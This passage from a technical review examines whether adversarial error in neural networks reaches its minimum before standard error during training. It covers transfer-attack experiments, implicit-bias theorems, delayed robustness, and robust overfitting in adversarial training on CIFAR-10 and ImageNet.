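In their first experiment, they trained one surrogate on the robust version and one on a non-robust version, saved both after every epoch, and used them to attack ten ordinarily trained targets. They reasoned that if networks move from robust to non-robust features, attacks from the robust surrogate should become less effective over training and attacks from the non-robust surrogate more effective, so the two curves should cross. The curves didn't cross. Both surrogates worked best around epochs 50 and 100 and got worse afterwards, as did a surrogate trained on the original images.

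The hypothesis may not predict an X, because it concerns a single network that has both kinds of feature available. The result is still a problem for the hypothesis, because a surrogate trained on mostly non-robust features has few robust ones to lose, yet it too declines late in training. Something other than a shift between the two kinds of feature must cause at least part of the decline.

The second experiment is more convincing. Gubri and colleagues trained the surrogate on the original images and attacked four targets, one trained on robust features and three on non-robust ones. If the surrogate relied more on non-robust features as training went on, its later versions should have been better at attacking the three non-robust targets. Instead, the same epoch was best against all four. Gubri and colleagues conclude that an early network resembles both kinds of target more closely than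 a fully trained one does.

They propose a different explanation, based on the learning rate. Their standard schedule divides the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100, and the best surrogate for all ten ordinary targets came from epochs 51 to 55. When they moved the cut to another epoch, the peak moved with it, and when they never cut the learning rate, there was no peak. The loss surface around the weights also suddenly became flatter after each cut, then slowly grew steeper. Training methods designed to find flat regions gave better surrogates than early stopping, by up to 28.8 percentage points, and the best of these surrogates came from the end of training, so training for longer does not have to cause the decline.

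These experiments measure how well a network's attacks work on other networks, which is only a proxy for the features it uses. Gubri and colleagues claim in their introduction to invalidate the hypothesis, but in their abstract they write that they "tend to refute" it, which fits this evidence better. They also don't measure the surrogate's own error under attack, so the peak at epochs 51 to 55 is not an estimate of t_adv. And since they tested once per epoch, they could have missed a robust phase that ended within the first few hundred steps. Still, the hypothesis's clear prediction about practical networks failed.

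### Classifiers that end up non-robust

Theorists know more about where classifiers end up than about the order in which they learn. When gradient flow trains a two-layer ReLU network with logistic loss and reaches a low enough training loss, the weights grow without limit and only their direction converges, as in logistic regression. The limit is a stationary point of the problem

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

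where yᵢ is +1 or −1. Training therefore favours small weights that still give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier, this also maximises the distance from the examples to the decision boundary, which is the best defence against a Euclidean attack on those examples. For a two-layer network, it can do the reverse.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) considers an example with d training inputs at right angles to one another, each of length √d, half of them in each class. A robust network can have a separate neuron for each input, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron inactive everywhere else. Changing the network's decision on a training input then takes a perturbation of length at least √d/2, which is 50 when d = 10,000.

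The weights must be larger to overcome the biases. A network with no biases and weights half as large gives exactly the same outputs on the training inputs, so it is a better solution to the minimisation problem. But without biases, each input lies at the point where all the other neurons switch on. A perturbation that leans slightly towards every input of the opposite class activates d/2 neurons at once. Their small contributions together move the output from 1 to −1, and the perturbation has a length of only 2.83 whatever the value of d.

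Vardi and colleagues prove that every stationary point has this weakness, in a network of any width, when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and there are not too many of them. With m examples, a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/m) is enough, and the same perturbation, up to its sign, works on every training input. In their experiments, the weakness also appeared with many more examples than the theorem allows.

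Those experiments provide little evidence about early stopping, however. Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond any practical stopping point. They also assigned the labels at random, so there was nothing to predict on new inputs and t_std has no meaning.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to test inputs. Its data form k clusters, each belonging to one class, with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d. Given at least a modest number of examples per cluster, gradient flow approaches a network that classifies new inputs accurately, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) can make it misclassify them. A different network exists that withstands perturbations of length √d/8. The gap between the two networks' robustness becomes arbitrarily large as the number of clusters grows.

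The robust network responds to one cluster direction at a time. The trained network behaves more like a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of all the cluster centres, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. Such a classifier is accurate on this data, but an attacker can push along all k directions at once. The example with 10,000 weak pixels has the same weakness, and in both cases the function is very smooth.

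### Would an earlier stop avoid this?

Neither theorem describes the network before the limit. A rough calculation suggests that early stopping would not help much on this kind of data, because the weakness appears as soon as the network learns anything.

Suppose the k clusters are perpendicular and very tight, with half in each class, and the network starts from tiny random weights. All its outputs are close to zero, so every example has the same influence on the gradient. A neuron that contributes to the positive class turns towards every positive cluster it is active on, and away from the negative ones until it is no longer active on them. It starts out active on about half of the k/2 positive clusters, so it ends up pointing towards the sum of about k/4 positive centres. Neurons for the negative class do the same with negative centres.

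This process, known as neuron alignment, happens while the outputs are still small. But a perturbation of length about 1.3·√(d/k) is already enough to change the network's decisions. That length is of the same order as the bound that Frei and colleagues prove for the end of training. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, it is about 13, compared with 100 for the inputs. The calculation is not a proof, and it ignores the spread within clusters and everything that happens between alignment and the limit. Whether the network becomes somewhat more or less robust in that period is an open question.

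Changing the activation function may improve robustness more than changing the stopping time. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) analyse neuron alignment on the same kind of clustered data and show that a network with a polynomial version of the ReLU becomes both accurate and robust under gradient flow. This is probably because raising a neuron's input to a power makes it respond most to the cluster it is already most aligned with. Training then strengthens that alignment until the neuron specialises in the cluster, as in the robust construction. In Li and Li's model, the same effect is harmful because the non-robust feature has the initial advantage.

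### What decides the order

Gradient descent learns a feature quickly if it contributes a lot to the gradient, summed over all the places and examples in which it appears. The feature's robustness depends on how far the attacker can change it relative to its strength. The hypothesis holds when the features that contribute most are also the most robust. This happens in linear regression when a few high-variance directions carry most of the signal and the attack is Euclidean, and apparently also at the top of the NTK spectrum for simple images. The hypothesis fails when a weak feature is spread over so many pixels, patches or clusters that it contributes more to the gradient than a strong one.

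In Li and Li's simulation, the network learns the non-robust feature first because the sum of its cubed strengths is 15, compared with 8 for the robust feature. If the robust patch had a strength of 3 instead of 2, the robust feature's sum would be 27, and the network would learn that feature first. With a plain ReLU, which is linear for positive inputs, the early growth rates would depend on the sums of the strengths instead of their cubes. The network would then learn the non-robust feature first even on this modified data, because the sums would be 15 and 3. So the order of learning depends on the network as well as the data, and looking at an image dataset as an attacker would is not enough to predict whether stopping early will help.

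## What do experiments on ordinarily trained networks show?

In some ordinarily trained networks, accuracy under attack peaks early and then falls while clean accuracy keeps rising or stays level. In others, accuracy under attack improves only long after clean accuracy has levelled off. Several experiments show that stopping early gives lower adversarial error than training to convergence, but none establishes that adversarial error generally reaches its minimum before standard error does.

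### Networks that become less robust with training

Donhauser and colleagues had proved the effect in linear models, and they looked for it in a small neural network trained on the handwritten digits 1 and 3 from MNIST. To get data with almost no label noise, they first removed ambiguous images. They trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons and discarded every image that at least one network needed more than 100 epochs to fit. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining images, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. After epoch 300 they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten. They measured robustness with a ten-step ℓ∞ attack on each test image.

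Donhauser and colleagues found in 2021 that accuracy under attack was significantly higher at its best epoch than at the end of training. This is good evidence that stopping early can give higher accuracy under attack than training to convergence, even when the labels contain hardly any noise. But they plot only the gain in accuracy under attack, so we can't tell whether clean accuracy peaked earlier or later.

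Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. During training they measured clean accuracy and accuracy under a ten-step Euclidean PGD attack of radius 0.25 on 1,000 images. They also measured the local input gradient similarity, which compares the direction of the loss gradient before and after a little random noise is added to the image, and is 1 if the direction doesn't change. This similarity fell as standard training went on, and they concluded that the network learns mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later.

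The similarity measure is a poor substitute for accuracy under attack. The previous section's linear classifier with 10,000 weak pixels has a gradient that points the same way everywhere, so its similarity is exactly 1, yet a small attack makes it wrong almost every time. A falling similarity shows that the network is becoming less linear around its inputs, but we can't use it to tell when accuracy under attack peaks.

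Benz and colleagues tested the order of learning more directly. They built training images whose robust features indicate one class and whose non-robust features indicate another, then checked which features the network's predictions followed. Accuracy measured by the robust features rose to around 80% in the first few epochs and then dropped sharply, while accuracy measured by the non-robust features climbed slowly and eventually overtook it. This supports the idea that networks learn robust features first, contrary to the experiments with transferred attacks.

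The artificial images may explain the disagreement. Their non-robust features are small perturbations that Benz and colleagues computed using another network, and these seem to be unusually hard to learn. When the training images contained no other useful features, ResNet18 needed about 25 epochs to do better than guessing. Non-robust features in natural images might be much easier to learn.

The order also depended on batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the mean and variance of the current batch. Without it, the network followed the robust features throughout training, so there was no late shift for early stopping to prevent. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, removing batch normalisation from a fully trained ResNet50, a deeper version of the same network, raised accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 29.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.6% to 92.2%. This reduces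 overall error if more than about 15% of inputs come from an attacker.

### An early peak in graph networks and in fine-tuning

The clearest description of adversarial error reaching its minimum before ordinary error concerns graph networks, which classify each item using its own features and those of the items linked to it. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, trained a two-layer graph network on Cora and CiteSeer, two collections of scientific papers linked by citations. The attacker could add or delete links, and the attack radius was the number of changes, which ranged from 10% to 40% of the number of links. On Cora, which has 5,208 links, the weakest attack changes about 520.

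Ennadir and colleagues measured clean accuracy and accuracy under attack at every epoch and averaged over ten runs. Clean accuracy rose to a plateau, whereas accuracy under attack peaked and then declined. They recommend stopping at that peak, where clean accuracy is already close to its final value. This matches the claim that t_adv comes before t_std, and suggests that stopping early loses little clean accuracy. However, their curves have no error bars, and the exact position of t_std on a plateau means little.

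Their theory doesn't explain the decline. They prove an upper bound on how far an attack can move the network's output, and the bound grows with the number of epochs t. For an ordinary network with several layers and an attack of radius r, it is

r × the product over layers of (2^t‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1)‖W*‖)

where W₀ and W* are a layer's initial weights and the weights to which training converges. After 300 epochs, the powers of two alone contribute a factor of about 10^180 for two layers, so the bound permits practically anything. Ennadir and colleagues point out that (1 + ηL)^t can replace 2^t, where η is the learning rate and L limits how fast the gradient can change. This is a large improvement, but a looser upper bound still doesn't mean that the network is less robust. They also show that if the loss is strongly convex, the corresponding bound gets tighter as training continues.

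The starting weights mattered much more in some of their other experiments. On MNIST, networks with different initialisation methods had similar clean accuracy, but their accuracy under attacks of radius 0.1 differed by around 60 percentage points between the best and worst. An experiment on stopping times therefore needs to include several initialisation methods and several random draws from each.

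*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven methods of fine-tuning, which adapts a network already trained on another task to a new dataset, on five datasets. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell steadily to about 10% at convergence. It fell slightly more gradually with methods that adjust only a few parameters in or around the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input.

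Stopping near step 400 would have raised accuracy under attack by about 15 points compared with training to convergence. If stopping then lowered clean accuracy by five points, it would still reduce overall error when more than a quarter of inputs came from an attacker. The paper attributes the later decline in accuracy under attack to the network's growing use of predictive but non-robust features. The curves are consistent with that explanation, but also with any other process that makes the network more sensitive late in training.

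### Networks that become robust long after fitting the data

Other experiments show the opposite order. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) continued training long after the networks had fitted the training data. Robustness to attacks appeared late, often well after accuracy on ordinary test data had stopped improving, and they called this delayed robustness. The networks included a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. In such a run, t_adv comes after t_std, and stopping when clean accuracy levels off would forgo most of the robustness.

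Their explanation starts from the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of the input space. They define local complexity as the density of these regions around a data point. During training, local complexity falls, rises and then falls again. In the second fall, the boundaries between regions move away from the training points, and the network becomes robust to PGD attacks. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), an overview of this line of work, adds that the network's output changes much less around the training points than it did just after interpolation. It recommends continued training, the reverse of early stopping, as a new defense against attacks.

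*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds the same late improvement with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. It tests a fully connected network on MNIST, a GPT language model trained on Shakespeare, and the language model Pythia 160M, trained on a large and varied text collection called The Pile. The attack radii are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.001, respectively. Text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by such small amounts, so the attacks on the language models presumably perturb the numerical vectors that represent the tokens. Robustness to these perturbations may be little evidence of robustness to an attacker who rewrites a prompt. Pythia 160M, with 160 million parameters, is also tiny by 2026 standards.

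Delayed robustness doesn't contradict the theorems on interpolating noisy labels, because a network trained on mostly correct labels has little noise to memorise.

This finding is harder to reconcile with the early peaks in fine-tuning and graph networks. Accuracy under attack may peak early, fall as the network fits the last training examples, and rise again much later, as adversarial risk in linear regression can also have two minima. The measured t_adv would then depend on how long the experiment ran, since a run of 300 epochs might end before the second rise. Alternatively, the two patterns may belong to different data and architectures.

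### Freezing part of a network early

The most recent evidence that training can undo an early form of robustness comes from Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*. They study natural corruptions such as noise, blur and fog rather than adversarial attacks, and their interventions stop the training of only part of the network. They measure neither t_adv nor the effect of ordinary early stopping.

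Yang and colleagues compared the internal features that ResNet-18 computes for a clean image with those it computes for a corrupted version. In the shallow layers, those closest to the input, the similarity between the two sets of features was highest early in training and then fell steadily. The deeper layers showed no such trend. They also took shallow layers from different epochs, froze them and retrained the rest of the network. The loss rose less sharply around perturbed inputs when the shallow layers came from an early epoch than when they came from a late one.

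They then tested two ways to preserve the early shallow layers:

- Early-Phase Stabilization freezes the shallow layers after a chosen epoch while the deeper layers continue to train.
- Asymmetric Weight Reversion lets all layers train for a while, resets the shallow ones to an earlier saved state, and from then on trains them at a much lower learning rate.

On ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the ImageNet test images, a normally trained ResNet-50 was 39.2% accurate. Freezing raised this to 42.5% and resetting to 43.1%. When Yang and colleagues combined the two methods with five common training techniques on ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points in nine of the ten combinations. On a smaller version of ImageNet with 100 classes, clean accuracy rose or fell by at most one point across five architectures.

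One of their own checks casts doubt on the explanation. They varied the freezing time from epoch 0 to epoch 40 and found that later freezing was slightly worse, even though a layer frozen at epoch 0 keeps its random starting weights and has learned nothing. Resetting the shallow layers to their state at any epoch from 0 to 30 worked about equally well. So at least part of the benefit seems to come from limiting how much the shallow layers learn, not from robust features they acquire early.

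The results may not apply to attacks either. Benz and colleagues found that networks without normalisation were more robust to random noise but less robust to fog and changes in contrast. Adversarial training had the same effects. A network can therefore become more robust to attacks while becoming less robust to some natural corruptions.

### How an early minimum can appear or vanish

An attack finds only some of the inputs that make a network fail, and the number it misses can change during training. Results from Benz and colleagues show that a weak attack can be misleading. Under a PGD attack of radius 1/255, VGG16 had an accuracy of 63% without batch normalisation and 56% with it. Under the single-step attack FGSM with radius 4/255, the order was reversed: accuracy was 23% without batch normalisation and 51% with it. A single step works badly when the gradient changes direction near the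 image. Their measure of gradient similarity near the image fell during training, so FGSM should become less effective at later epochs, which could hide an early peak in robustness.

Masked gradients have a similar effect. An attack such as PGD follows the gradient of the loss, but that gradient can become useless even when harmful perturbations exist nearby. With the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once its score is about 17 higher than the others. The computed gradient is then zero or distorted, and the attack may fail for numerical reasons alone. Because the scores keep growing during training, this is most likely after very long training. It could therefore falsely suggest delayed robustness. AutoAttack includes attacks that avoid the problem, which makes the late improvement on MNIST more credible.

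Even a reasonably strong attack can give an inaccurate estimate of adversarial accuracy for one network and not for another. Benz and colleagues ran PGD with two different loss functions at the same Euclidean radius of 0.25. For VGG16 without batch normalisation, the two accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other, but for ResNet50 without batch normalisation they were 29% and 17%. If the discrepancy varies as much between epochs as between networks, it could greatly change which epoch appears best for stopping.

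The best time to stop also depends on the attack radius. At a radius near zero, adversarial error is almost the same as standard error, so both are lowest at nearly the same point in training. At a large radius, every trained network fails. A network that gives every ImageNet picture the same label is right 0.1% of the time, with or without an attack. Three of the eight fully trained ImageNet networks that Benz and colleagues tested were right less often than that under the stronger of two ℓ∞ attacks of radius 1/255. In such cases, adversarial error could be lowest before training starts.

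Networks that give nearly the same answer for every input early in training also distort measures that don't count mistakes. Ennadir and colleagues plot the difference between clean and attacked accuracy, which is zero for a network that always gives the same answer. This difference tends to be small at the start of training because the network has little accuracy to lose. Their separate curve for accuracy under attack avoids the problem, since it rises before it falls.

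Measuring the loss instead of the error rate can create an early adversarial minimum out of nothing. Suppose a two-class classifier gets 5% of clean inputs and 30% of attacked inputs wrong. Its score is 1 in favour of the correct class when it is right and 1 against it when it is wrong. If further training only multiplies all scores by a factor α, no decision changes. With a share m of mistakes, the average logistic loss is

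m·ln(1 + e^α) + (1 − m)·ln(1 + e^(−α))

which is lowest at α = ln((1 − m)/m). Adversarial loss therefore reaches its minimum at α = 0.85 and clean loss at α = 2.94. Anyone who compared the two loss curves would conclude that the adversarial optimum came first, although both error rates stayed the same throughout.

The timing of a learning-rate cut can also determine when a peak occurs. When Gubri and colleagues moved the cut in their experiments with transferred attacks, the best epoch moved with it. A cut reduces the random movement of the weights between SGD steps, so clean and adversarial error may both change abruptly at that point. If both reach their minimum within an epoch or two of the cut, which one does so first may reflect the schedule rather than the order in which the network learns.

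Finally, the highest of many noisy accuracy measurements tends to overstate the true accuracy. An accuracy of 30% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the true accuracy stayed constant over 300 epochs and the measurement errors were independent, the highest measurement would be about four points too high on average. Using the same images at every epoch correlates the errors, which reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

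### A test of which optimum comes first

In a convincing test, experimenters would train networks from scratch on unperturbed data and save them often, especially in the first few epochs, when accuracy changes fastest. They would continue some runs far beyond interpolation, in case robustness improves late. At each saved state, they would measure clean error and error under a strong attack computed afresh for that state, using several radii at which trained networks still clearly beat a constant prediction.

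They would then choose t_adv and t_std on one set of held-out examples and measure standard and adversarial error at both times on a different set. Repeating this with different random seeds and initialisation methods would show whether t_adv is reliably earlier than t_std. At least one version of the experiment should keep the learning rate constant.

If clean error is practically the same from epoch 100 to epoch 300, random fluctuation determines which epoch counts as t_std. The test should therefore compare the lowest adversarial error overall with the lowest adversarial error among epochs whose clean error is indistinguishable from the best. If the two are equal, a practitioner can have the most robust model without giving up clean accuracy, and it makes little sense to say that one optimum comes first.

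None of these studies meets all the conditions. Donhauser and colleagues compare the best epoch with the last one, and Benz and colleagues rely mainly on an indirect measure and artificial images. Ennadir and colleagues report the expected order but give no measure of uncertainty. The fine-tuning experiments start from networks that have already learned many features. In the experiments on delayed robustness, the order is reversed.

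The closest experiment is still Peng and Yang's small regression on cars' fuel economy, in which median adversarial error reached its minimum before median standard error did. But they chose the best epochs using the same test errors that they reported.

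## Why does adversarial training also need to be stopped early?

Adversarial training needs early stopping because a network can memorise the attacked versions of its training images without becoming more robust on new ones. On several datasets, error under attack reaches its minimum while clean error is still falling. This is the best-documented case of the two errors reaching their minima at different times, but it is weak evidence about standard training, which doesn't use attacked images.

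### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, the network trains on images that an attack has perturbed. For CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues used a ten-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. They trained for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Test error under attack dropped suddenly after the first learning rate cut, reached its minimum within a few epochs and then climbed, while error on the attacked training images kept falling.

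They found the same pattern on four datasets and for two kinds of attack. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table gives the percentage test error at the checkpoint with the lowest error under attack and at the end of training.

| Dataset and attack | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, end | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
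| SVHN, ℓ2 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

In the first five rows, clean error is lower at the end of training than at the most robust checkpoint, which fits the claim that t_adv comes before t_std. The differences are small. They are clearest for the ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on SVHN they are about as large as the fluctuation between neighbouring epochs.

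In these cases, stopping early raises clean error much less than it lowers error under attack. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ attack, it lowers error under attack by 8.2 points and raises clean error by 0.5, so it reduces overall error if more than about 6% of inputs come from an attacker. On CIFAR-100 under the same attack, that threshold is 17%.

In the last three rows, clean error also rises, so stopping early improves both kinds of error, but the table doesn't show which reached its minimum first. The ImageNet runs are also unusual because Rice and colleagues continued training robust networks that another group had released, rather than starting from scratch. The networks' error under the ℓ∞ attack first improved from 66.4% to 62.7% and later became much worse and very unstable.

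Rice and colleagues varied the width of their CIFAR-10 network to test whether adversarial training needs early stopping because the network is too large for its training set. Doubling the usual width lowered the best error under attack from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. The larger network's error still rose by seven percentage points when it was trained too long.

### Why standard training may behave differently

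Adversarial training is designed to lower error under attack. When that error falls on the training images but rises on test images, the network is overfitting in the ordinary sense, and early stopping is the usual remedy. Standard training is not designed to lower error under attack. The error may rise because the network memorises noise, starts to use fragile features, or develops larger weights. It may also fall very late in training, as in the experiments on delayed robustness.

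Robust overfitting also depends on the strength of the attack used in training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, varied this strength from zero, which is standard training, to 20/255. Weak attacks caused little or no robust overfitting, while the overfitting was worst at around 10/255 and milder again for stronger attacks. The cause of the overfitting at 8/255 therefore seems to depend on the training attack and to be largely absent without one.

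### Explanation 1: attacks make training unstable

One theoretical account considers how much any single training example affects the trained weights. In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) imagine training two copies of a model on datasets that differ in one of their n examples. If the copies end up with similar weights, the model can't have memorised much about that example, and its loss on new data must be close to its training loss.

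In standard training with a smooth convex loss and small steps, two copies of a model trained on datasets that differ in one of n examples can move further apart only when the differing example comes up, which happens once in n steps on average. In adversarial training, a tiny difference in the weights can change which perturbation is worst, so the two copies may train on different versions of the same image. Every step can then push them further apart.

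Xiao and colleagues prove that after T steps of size α, the expected gap between test loss and training loss under attack is at most

(2L²/n + Lη) · Tα

Here L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and η is proportional to the attack radius r. The first term is the usual one and shrinks as the dataset grows. The second comes from the attack, grows with training time and doesn't shrink with more data.

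The bound suggests a stopping time. Training for longer also brings the model closer to the lowest possible training loss, with a remaining error of at most about D²/(Tα), where D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. The sum of the two bounds is smallest at

Tα = D / √(2L²/n + Lη)

If all the constants are 1, so that η = 2r, then with 50,000 examples and r = 0.03 the best value of Tα is about 4. Without an attack it is 158, and it keeps growing with the size of the dataset. The absolute numbers mean little, but the comparison shows how an attack could make early stopping necessary in a problem that otherwise rarely needs it.

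However, the bound explains the CIFAR-10 curve poorly. When the step size varies, Tα becomes the sum of the step sizes. In the training runs of Rice and colleagues, 95% of that sum accumulates in the first 100 epochs, before the learning rate drops. The bound therefore allows most of the overfitting to happen before the drop and very little afterwards, which is the reverse of what they observed.

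Two other observations fit the theorem poorly. The attack term grows steadily with the radius, whereas Wang and colleagues saw overfitting become milder beyond 10/255. And since that term doesn't depend on n, more data should help only slightly, but Rice and colleagues found that 500,000 additional images largely removed the upward trend in error under attack. They don't contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper limit and assumes a convex loss that deep networks don't have. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far the two copies can separate, which grows like r√T, so the instability is real in the worst case, but it doesn't seem to determine when networks overfit in practice.

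### Explanation 2: the network memorises misleading features

Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game between an attacker, who perturbs the training images, and a trainer, who adjusts the weights. While the learning rate is high, the two are balanced, and error under attack stays roughly constant. Lowering the learning rate lets the trainer make finer adjustments. The two are then no longer balanced, because the network can memorise individual attacked images.

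This would harm robustness on new images. For example, suppose an attacker adds a faint pattern that the network associates with dogs to a training image of a cat, and the network classifies the image as a dog. After the learning rate drops, the network memorises that this image is a cat, and so learns that the faint dog pattern can mean "cat". An attacker can then take a test image of a dog, strengthen a pattern typical of dogs, and make the network classify it as a cat. Before the network memorised the cat image, the attacker had to find a pattern from a different class, which is harder when starting from an image of a dog.

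Wang and colleagues tested several consequences of this story:

- They collected attacked training images that the network got wrong at epoch 60 and tried them again on networks from epoch 150 onwards. With a constant learning rate, the later networks classified fewer than 25% correctly. After a cut in the learning rate, they got most of them right.
- If the network confused cats with dogs on attacked training images before the cut, it became more likely to confuse dogs with cats on attacked test images afterwards. This reversed pattern was almost absent when the learning rate stayed constant.
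- They planted stronger fragile features in the training images. After a cut, these did more damage to test accuracy under attack, while without a cut the damage was much smaller.

The reversal of the confusions is the most persuasive of these results, because a general loss of robustness wouldn't produce it. Other kinds of memorisation, such as memorising wrong labels, wouldn't obviously produce it either.

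The role of the learning rate is less clear. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs overfitted whenever the learning rate was cut, and didn't if it was left alone. But Rice and colleagues saw robust overfitting on SVHN before any cut, as early as the ninth epoch for the ℓ2 attack. They had started those runs at a learning rate of 0.01, which their CIFAR-10 runs reached only after the first cut. So a low learning rate seems to permit the memorisation, whether training starts at that rate or reaches it through a cut.

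Keeping the learning rate high isn't a good solution, because cutting it also produces the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules. All of them led to overfitting, and the best checkpoint under each was less robust than the best one under the sudden cut. A schedule in which the learning rate rises and then falls to zero came closest to avoiding overfitting, since its best checkpoint was near the end of training. With a single-step attack that takes less compute and only 50 epochs, such a schedule ended at 53.2% error under attack, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. But this works only if the number of epochs is chosen well, which is a form of early stopping.

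### The same problem in linear regression

Linear regression shows how adversarial training can work against its own purpose. An attack of size r turns a clean error of e into a worst-case squared error of (|e| + rB)², where B is the dual norm of the weights. In standard training, the pull towards a label fades as the error approaches zero. In adversarial training, the slope of the squared error with respect to |e| is 2(|e| + rB), which never falls below 2rB. Adversarial training therefore pulls harder towards an exact fit of every training label, including any noise. It also penalises large weights, but if r is small, the pull towards the labels outweighs this penalty.

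In the earlier example of 100 noisy training examples with one main feature and 10,000 minor ones, a short calculation shows that adversarial training against Euclidean attacks of radius below about 0.04 converges to exactly the same interpolating weights as standard training. Training on attacks therefore brings no benefit if it runs to convergence. At r = 0.03, those weights have an adversarial risk of about 0.18, while stopping soon after the model has learned the main feature gives a risk of about 0.02.

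Sabelli's exact analysis of adversarial training in high dimensions helps to show what goes wrong. For least squares under Euclidean attack, he proves that adversarial training behaves like ridge regression with a penalty that changes along the way:

λ = (r² + c·r·A/B) / (1 + c·r·B/A)

Here c ≈ 0.798 as before, and A is now the typical size of the model's error measured against noisy labels. The penalty is large when the errors are large compared with the weights, and it vanishes as A/B approaches zero.

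Sabelli's model is trained on a fresh example at every step, so it can't memorise anything. With label noise, its error never falls below the noise level and the penalty never vanishes. For noise of variance 1, weights of length 1 and r = 0.1, the penalty is 0.083. On a fixed training set, the training error can fall towards zero while the weights grow. If the formula still holds roughly there, an error of 0.01 and weights of length 10 give a penalty of only 0.0001, so the protection disappears just as the model begins to fit the noise.

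Since Sabelli's setting excludes repeated examples, it can't reproduce robust overfitting. In linear regression, long training under attack is harmful only if the training set is fixed and the model can fit it too closely. The experiment with 500,000 extra images suggests the same for deep networks.

His analysis may also explain part of the sudden improvement when the learning rate drops. Without label noise, some constant learning rates guarantee steady progress in ordinary least squares, but none guarantees that adversarial training moves steadily towards the most robust weights. Near those weights, updates from single attacked examples keep pushing the model's weights away, and smaller steps reduce this effect.

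### Can other methods replace early stopping?

Early stopping accounts for much of what once looked like progress in adversarial training. TRADES is a variant that explicitly balances clean error against error under attack. Its published error under attack on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, a large improvement on plain adversarial training at the time. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on using an early checkpoint. When they trained TRADES to convergence, its error under attack rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training had an error of 42.3% when they stopped it early and tested it with the same network and attack.

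They then used a smaller network on CIFAR-10 to compare early stopping with common remedies for overfitting. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty keeps the weights small. Cutout blanks out a square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The last row uses 500,000 extra unlabelled images, with labels from an ordinary classifier. Errors are again in per cent.

| Method | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, end | Clean, best checkpoint |
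|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 46.7 | – | 18.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 15.4 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 51.4 or 55.2 | 14.9 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 16.4 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 19.0 |
| Extra images | 40.2 | 47.1 | 17.2 |

(Rice and colleagues give two different final errors for the ℓ2 penalty.)

Early stopping alone gives an error under attack of 46.9% even when the checkpoint is chosen on held-out images. No method trained to the end beats that, though Cutout comes fairly close. Rice and colleagues also conclude that none of these methods except the extra images adds much to early stopping. That holds for error under attack, but early stopping with the ℓ2 penalty has a clean error 3.3 points lower than early stopping alone and is just as robust, which would be a substantial gain if it held up in repeated runs.

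With extra images, error under attack no longer rose steadily, but it fluctuated by almost ten percentage points between epochs even after training had converged. The 40.2% figure is the lowest of many noisy measurements on the test set, so part of the improvement over 47.1% may be luck.

Later methods reduce the need for early stopping much more. Wang and colleagues compared several on CIFAR-10, choosing the stopping point on held-out images and measuring error with AutoAttack. Weight averaging uses a running average of the weights from throughout training instead of the latest ones. Distillation trains the network on the graded predictions of other networks as well as the labels. Weight perturbation trains the network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. Wang and colleagues' own method, ReBAT, combines weight averaging with a smaller cut in the learning rate and a penalty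 for differences between the current and averaged networks' predictions.

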